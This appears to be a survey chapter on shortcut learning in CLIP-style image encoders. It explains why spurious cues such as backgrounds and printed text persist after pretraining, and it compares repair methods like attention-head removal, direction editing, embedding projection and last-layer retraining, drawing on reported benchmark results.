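Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that changing one sparse-autoencoder feature in a language model often affects several behaviours, and that the effect varies between inputs. They cite a feature for refusing requests that was found with chat data and did not carry over to ordinary web text. Similarly, a feature that represents logos in product photographs might represent something else in X-rays.

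RaVL partly addresses the 2022 objection by examining every region of every test image, whereas an analyst who looks at a few maps may never see an image with the cue. RaVL still can't find a cue that is absent from the dataset, and it needs class labels.

The most direct way to answer all of these objections is to change the cue and measure the effect on the prediction. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's internals should predict the result of a test that could prove it wrong. The purple dots and the copyright tag on the Ferrari were tests of this kind. Clark and colleagues' result weakens the heat map as evidence about the horse classifier, but it doesn't change the finding that the classifier labeled the Ferrari a horse once the tag was added.

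If researchers test every warning, false alarms do less harm than misses. In the example with 100 models, the 27 false warnings lead to 27 unnecessary tests, while the one missed model goes untested. This reasoning holds only when the tests are easy to run. Pasting a tag onto a picture is easy, but replacing a background cleanly is not.

### Who names the cue, and who calls it spurious

A method that uses a contrastive model to name concepts can inherit that model's shortcuts, as with MobileCLIP's labels for CLIP's components. Visual concept ranking also uses the labels to determine the concept directions. If OpenCLIP associates snow with polar bears, the direction for "polar bear" will partly represent snow, and an audited model that relies on snow may appear in the ranking to recognize polar bears correctly.

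Wrong names did occur in the skin-lesion study. OpenCLIP labeled ink as bleeding under the skin, and a "hair" concept responded mainly to scalps. In the tests with simple shapes, the expected names failed for two of the eight pairs of features, so Janizek and colleagues used the highest-ranked words instead, including "loops" for empty shapes and "cube" for solid ones. They could do this because they already knew what the features were. An analyst searching for an unknown shortcut would have had to guess that "cube" meant a solid fill.

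Researchers can reduce the risk by looking at the images behind each name, as Janizek and colleagues did with the ink. A labelling model with different training data would also help if it hasn't learned the same associations. For example, Liu and colleagues' search for text heads worked better when they measured image similarity with DINOv2 instead of CLIP.

Even a correctly identified cue may not be a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that deciding this ultimately requires expertise in the subject. In planted tests, researchers choose a cue they know is irrelevant, such as a red rectangle, which has nothing to do with the number nine. It is less clear whether the cues RaVL found in ready-made models are shortcuts. One CLIP model recognised 38.9% of restaurant patios when chairs were visible and 15.6% when they weren't. Varma and colleagues list this as a spurious correlation,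 but chairs help distinguish a restaurant patio from an ordinary one, and a person might also need to see them to answer correctly.

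## Why shortcuts from pretraining are hard to remove

When researchers find a shortcut in a classifier built for one task, they can collect images that break the correlation and retrain it. This is much harder with a pretrained encoder. Most of its users can't repeat its training on hundreds of millions of captioned images, and a cue that causes errors in one user's task may be useful in another's.

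### What stands in the way

Pretraining rewards shortcuts that help the model match images with captions. CLIP learned to respond to printed text for this reason, and a developer who removed the text features and resumed training on the same data would probably see them return.

The standard remedies also need information that web data doesn't contain. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, trains a model to lower the loss of its worst group, so every training image needs a group label. Just Train Twice avoids these labels by giving extra weight to the images that a first model got wrong, but developers still need group-labelled validation images to choose the settings. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that there is no general way to identify shortcuts without any such information, because two causal explanations can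 fit the same data equally well, as when every picture of a cow has grass in it.

One person working full time, at one second per image, would need about 56 years to label a single cue in CLIP's 400 million training images. Software is faster, but the chest-drain studies showed that automatic labels can be unreliable. It is also unclear what the groups would be, because CLIP trained on captions, with no fixed list of classes.

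#### What a new last layer can't restore

A classifier trained on frozen features can use only the information in those features. Suppose photographs of two fish species differ by an average of 0.01 along the most useful direction in the embedding, while photographs of the same species vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best linear classifier is right about 52% of the time, however many balanced examples it trains on. If the average difference were 0.3, it would be right about 93% of the time.

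A feature can also be present but weak. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that CLIP's weak response to fish makes fish classifiers vulnerable to even mild spurious correlations. This could happen partly because training often penalises large weights. For example, to change the score by 1, a classifier needs a weight of 10 on a fish feature that varies by 0.1, but a weight of 1 on a cue that varies by 1. Under the usual squared penalty, the penalty is 100 times as large for the fish feature, so the classifier may use the cue even if the cue is right less often.

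The evidence suggests that CLIP's features are weakened more than they are missing. A linear classifier on those features could still tell most fish apart when every photograph also showed people. The clearest case of missing features is VSE++, the small model that learned to recognize planted numbers and almost nothing else.

#### One flaw, many classifiers

If twenty hospitals build classifiers on the same X-ray encoder, each may have to discover the same shortcut, collect images without it and test a fix. Kauffmann and colleagues doubt that this is sustainable, since the work must be repeated for every new task. They add that a flawed encoder can stay in use even after the flaw is known, because retraining a large encoder is expensive and developers release new versions only periodically.

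Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can also increase its reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes this as the Whac-a-Mole effect, which Li and colleagues documented in 2023. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to use an unknown one, which a test for the known shortcut won't reveal.

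The training loss suggests one way this could happen. As with the planted numbers, the pressure to learn fades as the model becomes confident. If a developer removes a logo that had brought the probability of the correct class to 0.99, and that probability falls to 0.5, the pressure becomes 50 times as strong. The model can then reduce it by learning whichever remaining cue is easiest, which may be the truck's shape or the road.

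#### Fine-tuning on clean data

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases from pretraining tend to remain after fine-tuning, and that they can persist even when the new data doesn't contain them. A shortcut can persist in this way when its cue is absent from the new data. For example, if none of the new images has a logo, the model's response to logos doesn't affect the training loss, so fine-tuning can leave that response largely unchanged, and it will still be there when the model is used on images with logos.

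Evidence from CLIP's weights fits this account. According to *From Weights to Concepts*, fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly CLIP uses features it already has, and adds few new ones.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They found that fine-tuned models could inherit biases from spurious correlations with a sensitive attribute and from having too few images of one group. Fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data corrected both kinds of bias, often with a negligible effect on performance. The two findings are compatible, because data that merely lacks a bias can leave an existing one in place, while data chosen to counteract it can correct it. But choosing such data requires knowing about the bias, and the pretrained models that people download seldom come with a list of their biases.

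### Repairs inside the encoder

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder by removing the early-layer feature maps that responded most strongly to text. (A feature map records where in the image one learned pattern appears.) This pruning raised accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0% when every truck picture had a logo, and hardly changed it on the original pictures (85.0% to 85.2%). They had to know that text was the cue, but didn't need to label any groups.

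They used the same approach on D2Neighbors, the inspection model that relied on very fine detail, by blurring its input. The blur raised its F1 score, which reflects both missed defects and false alarms, from 0.80 to 0.93 under the new resizing method that had caused it to miss defects. The repair of CLIP is impressive for such a simple edit, but the main results for the pruned encoder cover only trucks. They don't show that one repair helps many downstream tasks, which is the main reason to repair the encoder.

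#### Removing heads by their descriptions

Researchers can remove individual attention heads from a Vision Transformer because the final class token is a sum that includes each head's contribution. To find which contributions matter, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, replaced the direct contributions of all the feed-forward networks with their averages. ImageNet accuracy fell by only about 1 to 3 points. Nearly all the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which have a total of 64 heads in ViT-L/14.

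They developed TextSpan to describe these heads. From a pool of 3,498 sentences, it picks the one whose text direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output. It then subtracts that direction and picks the next sentence. One head's sentences were about places, such as "Picture taken in Cyprus", and another's were about colours. Many heads had no clear theme.

The team read the lists, labelled the heads by hand, and replaced the output of each location-related head with its average. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for ViT-L/14, from 45.6% to 57.5% for ViT-B/16 and from 37.2% to 43.3% for ViT-H/14. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result, which was 57.7% for ViT-L/14, 52.3% for ViT-B/16 and 37.0% for ViT-H/14. The best of five trials overstates the typical effect of removing random heads, but more than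 half of the gain for ViT-B/16 may have had little to do with locations.

#### Finding heads from mistakes

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, replaced the manual labelling with a comparison of CLIP's right and wrong answers. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, uses only images whose background contradicts the bird, of which the Waterbirds training set has 240. For each image it finds the head that contributes most to the decision between the two classes. If $q_h$ is the share of images in which head $h$ comes first, the method calculates

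$$d_h=q_h^{\text{wrong}}-q_h^{\text{right}}$$

Suppose one head ranks first in 40% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, a difference of 25 percentage points. Another ranks first in 10% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones, a difference of −35 points. The method treats the first head as a source of the shortcut and the second as a source of information about the bird. It ignores small differences.

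It then replaces the output of the shortcut heads with their average and strengthens the bird heads. For the second step, GPT-4o describes visual differences between the classes, and CLIP's text encoder turns each pair of descriptions into a direction $u$. The method changes a bird head's output $z$ to

$$z'=z+\frac{z\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

which doubles the part of $z$ that lies along $u$. (Oddly, the example pair in the paper is "water background" and "land background". Strengthening that direction would strengthen the shortcut, so the example may be a slip.)

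Removing the shortcut heads and strengthening the bird heads together raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 74.6%. Removing the shortcut heads helped on its own, but strengthening the bird heads helped substantially more. Much of the improvement therefore comes from making the model rely more on the bird, and a good score doesn't show that it has stopped using the background.

Yeo and colleagues also concluded that the heads they had removed link backgrounds with kinds of bird, rather than simply encoding the background. With these heads switched off, CLIP could still name the background fairly well, while switching off a different head damaged that ability much more. If they are right, a developer could weaken the link and keep the information about the background. This didn't work for gender, because in a test with generated pictures of people at work, the same heads encoded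 gender and linked it with occupations.

#### Editing part of a head

A head can carry several kinds of information, and removing it loses them all. SITH, the method in *From Weights to Concepts*, edits single directions within a head. Each head has a weight matrix that determines what it copies from the patches to the class token. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

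The head reads along direction $u_i$ and writes along direction $v_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. In ViT-L/14, each head has 64 such pairs, or 4,096 across the last four layers. SITH uses CLIP's text embeddings to describe each direction as a combination of a few concepts from a long list, favoring concepts that are related to one another. For example, one direction matched "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and "late december".

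To suppress winter scenes, a developer sets that direction's $\sigma_i$ to zero and leaves the head's other 63 directions unchanged. This requires a name for the cue but no images, so an unrepresentative image collection can't distort the descriptions. CLIP's own associations can still distort them, as in other methods that use a contrastive model to name concepts.

### Repairs to the embedding

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) leaves the image encoder alone and changes the text embeddings. The user describes the cue in prompts, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and the difference between their embeddings gives a direction $b$. In the simplest version, the method removes this direction from every class embedding $v$:

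$$v'=v-\frac{v\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b$$

Suppose the first number in an embedding describes the bird and the second the background. The embedding of "waterbird" is (0.6, 0.8), that of "landbird" is (−0.6, −0.8), and that of a photograph of a waterbird on land is (0.5, −0.5). The photograph scores −0.1 for "waterbird" and 0.1 for "landbird", so CLIP wrongly labels it "landbird". The projection sets the second number in each class embedding to zero, which leaves (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0). The scores are then 0.3 and −0.3, and CLIP correctly labels the photograph "waterbird".

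Prompts describe a cue only roughly, so the published method also calibrates the projection. But the image embeddings still encode the background, so a developer who trains a linear classifier on those embeddings does not benefit from the repair.

RoboShot, a related method, works on the image embedding and asks a language model which features are useful and which are spurious. Yeo and colleagues compared these methods on OpenCLIP models without training any weights. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent.

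| Repair | Source of information about the cue | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Removing heads with TextSpan | a person reads the descriptions | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Projecting the text embedding | prompts that name the cue | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| RoboShot | a language model | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | group labels | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
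| Locate-Then-Correct, no group labels | CLIP's own guesses | 61.8 | 75.5 | 73.7 |

Locate-Then-Correct with group labels beat the best of the older methods by 5.2, 1.3 and 10.6 points. The gain of more than 50% reported in the paper's abstract fits this benchmark only if the comparison is with weaker results, such as unrepaired CLIP. Text projection did well on two models but cut the third's average accuracy from 69.5% to 41.9%, so a developer should test a repair on the exact model it is for. Results also vary between research teams. Removing location heads from a ViT-L/14 gave 72.9% in Gandelsman and colleagues' experiment and 61.8% in this one, a larger difference than many of those between methods.

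#### From pasted birds to real photographs

The same repairs did almost nothing on CounterAnimal, the collection of real animal photographs with easy and hard backgrounds. Yeo and colleagues report these accuracies on the hard photographs, in percent:

| Repair | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| Removing heads with TextSpan | 52.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| Projecting the text embedding | 52.9 | 60.0 | 70.4 |
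| RoboShot | 53.5 | 65.8 | 72.1 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2 | 66.3 | 73.8 |

Locate-Then-Correct gained at most 1.1 points, compared with 21 to 30 points on Waterbirds, and the other methods made CLIP worse. Part of the reason may be that the team reused the shortcut heads it had found on Waterbirds, and a head that links water with waterbirds needn't link snow with polar bears. The task also has many classes instead of two, which makes it harder to choose which directions to strengthen or remove.

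There may also have been less to repair. If many hard photographs are hard because of the animal's pose or its resemblance to another species, as *Concept Regions Matter* argues, removing the background's influence can't recover much accuracy. Whichever explanation is right, a large gain on Waterbirds is poor evidence that a repair will help with ordinary photographs.

### Retraining the last layer

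*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduces deep feature reweighting, which keeps the encoder fixed and retrains the final linear layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. In this set the background no longer predicts the bird, so the new layer has to use other features. The method takes little compute, but it needs group labels and enough images from the rarest group. A balanced set made from the Waterbirds training images could have at most 56 images per group, because only 56 of them show waterbirds on land.

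*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* tested what happens when those rare images are missing. With a pretrained ResNet-50 and the full training data, deep feature reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.7%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training. When the researchers removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data, deep feature reweighting fell to 15.1%, while ordinary training fell to 33.4%. Group DRO fell from 82.2% to 27.6%.

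A new linear layer could reach 90.7% on the full data only because the encoder's fixed features already distinguished the birds well. Dai and Joshi's balanced classifier supports the same conclusion for CLIP. On Waterbirds, at least, the features needed to identify the birds were still recoverable despite the shortcut.

*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) describes a way to remove a spurious concept from a trained classifier without group labels or retraining. The classifier uses the image's similarity to each concept on a list, such as parts of a bird or kinds of scenery, rather than using CLIP's image embedding directly. It combines these similarity scores through a few intermediate nodes. To remove a concept, the user sets all of its weights to zero, including those for its interactions with other concepts, and the program rescales the rest. The paper reports that this worked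 about as well as methods that require group labels or retraining.

The user still has to recognise which concepts are spurious. A concept's score may also rise when the concept isn't in the picture. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that CLIP's score for "tail" rises for pictures that show only a cat's face, because CLIP mixes related concepts. Similarly, a score for "webbed feet" might rise whenever there is water in the picture, even if "water" has been deleted from the list of concepts.

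Repairs to the classifier can also be combined with repairs to the encoder. Yeo and colleagues trained a small classifier with Just Train Twice, which reweights the training images, and then applied Locate-Then-Correct. The second step raised worst-group accuracy from 72.3% to 86.4% for ViT-B/16, from 81.6% to 89.6% for ViT-L/14 and from 85.7% to 89.1% for ViT-H/14, so reweighting alone had evidently left some of the problem in place.

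### Changing the training data

If a dataset has no waterbirds on land, a developer can make some. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* does this in three steps:

- A small network learns to separate birds from backgrounds, using 287 Waterbirds images in which people had marked the patches that belong to the bird.
- An image generator fills the hole that the bird leaves in each background.
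- During training, the program pastes each bird onto a background taken from an image of a randomly chosen class.

The resulting classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of about 92% even without any original images that broke the correlation. The best competing method, which used perfect outlines of every bird, reached 79.1%. The user has to know that the cue is in the background but doesn't have to label the backgrounds. Waterbirds suits this method unusually well, though, because its test images are also birds pasted onto backgrounds.

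The method retrains a classifier and doesn't repair CLIP. Using it in contrastive pretraining would mean separating objects from backgrounds in hundreds of millions of images, many without a single clear object. Swapping backgrounds would also make some captions false. For example, "a polar bear on the ice" might be paired with an image of a polar bear on a beach.

#### Filtering and scale

Developers of the next encoder can also choose better data and train a larger model. Wang and colleagues found that both reduce the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal. For ViT-H/14, for example, the drop was 12.6 points with LAION-2B and 9.4 with the more carefully filtered DFN-5B. The error rates behind these drops are more mixed. The table shows them in percent, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

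| Model | Training data | Errors, easy photos | Errors, hard photos | Hard ÷ easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 26.8 | 46.8 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 17.8 | 33.7 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 12.4 | 23.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 10.7 | 20.1 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 9.2 | 19.5 | 2.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 11.5 | 20.9 | 1.8 |

Going from the smallest to the largest LAION-2B model halved the errors on both hard and easy photographs. In every row, errors are about twice as common on the hard backgrounds as on the easy ones. Larger models and better data made CLIP better at recognising animals in general, but on this measure they didn't make it less dependent on the setting.

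The results are more favourable on effective robustness, where Wang and colleagues did find an improvement. The two measures apply different standards to a better model, and neither is wrong. The COVAR results fit the more cautious reading, since the background's share of errors was not clearly smaller in larger models.

### When there are few examples to learn from

Researchers usually test repairs under better conditions than users have. Delzer and Bender compared five methods on image classifiers, using very little data and an extremely strong correlation between cue and class. They kept the correlation in the validation data, which developers use to choose a method's settings. Two of the methods were Group DRO and deep feature reweighting. The other three came from explainable AI. P-ClArC removes the cue's direction from a model's internal vectors, RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that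 direction, and counterfactual knowledge distillation adds generated counterexamples to the training data.

The first four of these methods need group labels. The researchers tested each of the four twice, once with correct labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy sorts a model's heat maps into clusters so that a person can label a whole cluster at once. SpRAy worked poorly for complex features and for very small groups, where labels matter most.

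Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistently effective method, and the methods from explainable AI generally did better than the other two. Bender had helped to develop counterfactual knowledge distillation, so an independent team should repeat the comparison. Group DRO may also have been at a disadvantage, because developers normally use it from the start of training, while the comparison used it to correct a model that had already learned the shortcut.

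Delzer and Bender found that choosing models and settings was unreliable when the validation set had very few images from the rare groups, and this finding doesn't depend on which method performed best. If the rarest group has five validation images, a single image changes its accuracy by 20 percentage points, so a developer comparing ten settings could easily pick one that scored well by chance. Delzer and Bender also criticise earlier evaluations for using validation sets with plenty of images from the rare groups, which makes a repair look easier to apply than it is.

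### Repair the encoder once, or each use?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue for dealing with shortcuts while building the encoder, so that existing and future applications all benefit. The difficulty of removing shortcuts later strongly supports this argument. A hospital with a few dozen images can't reliably detect a shortcut, let alone validate a repair, whereas the encoder's developer has more data, more computing power and access to the training process. Only a change to the encoder can recover a feature that pretraining has suppressed. If biases survive fine-tuning on clean data, users can't rely on collecting their own data carefully to avoid them.

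A counterargument is that an encoder has no single task, so its developer can't always say which cues are spurious. For example, Gandelsman and colleagues removed location heads to improve bird classification, but in the same paper they used individual heads to search for images that share a property, such as location. Similarly, removing the text heads made CLIP much worse at reading. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that detecting people may be useful for many tasks, although it interferes with recognising fish.

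Changing an encoder that people already use also creates work for them. If an update changes the embeddings, anyone who trained a linear classifier on the old ones may have to retrain it or at least test it again, though they may not have to search for the shortcut themselves.

Whether to remove a shortcut from the encoder itself depends largely on how specialised the encoder is. A hospital's printed annotations on chest X-rays are very unlikely to be legitimate evidence of disease, so the developer of a chest X-ray encoder has good reason to suppress them for all users. Suppressing printed text in a general encoder would harm users who need it to read signs or labels. For a general encoder, it is safer to correct each application separately. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, made a melanoma classifier less sensitive to red without altering its underlying encoder.

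Edits to heads and directions also make the choice less stark than when changing an encoder meant retraining it, because they require no new training and a user can reverse them. The developer could search for shortcuts once, since small users are least able to do that part, and publish the heads or directions involved. Each user could then decide which shortcuts are spurious and switch those off. The evidence suggests that such switches would work well for written words, but it is much weaker for backgrounds, where the best head edit so far improved accuracy on real photographs by about one point.
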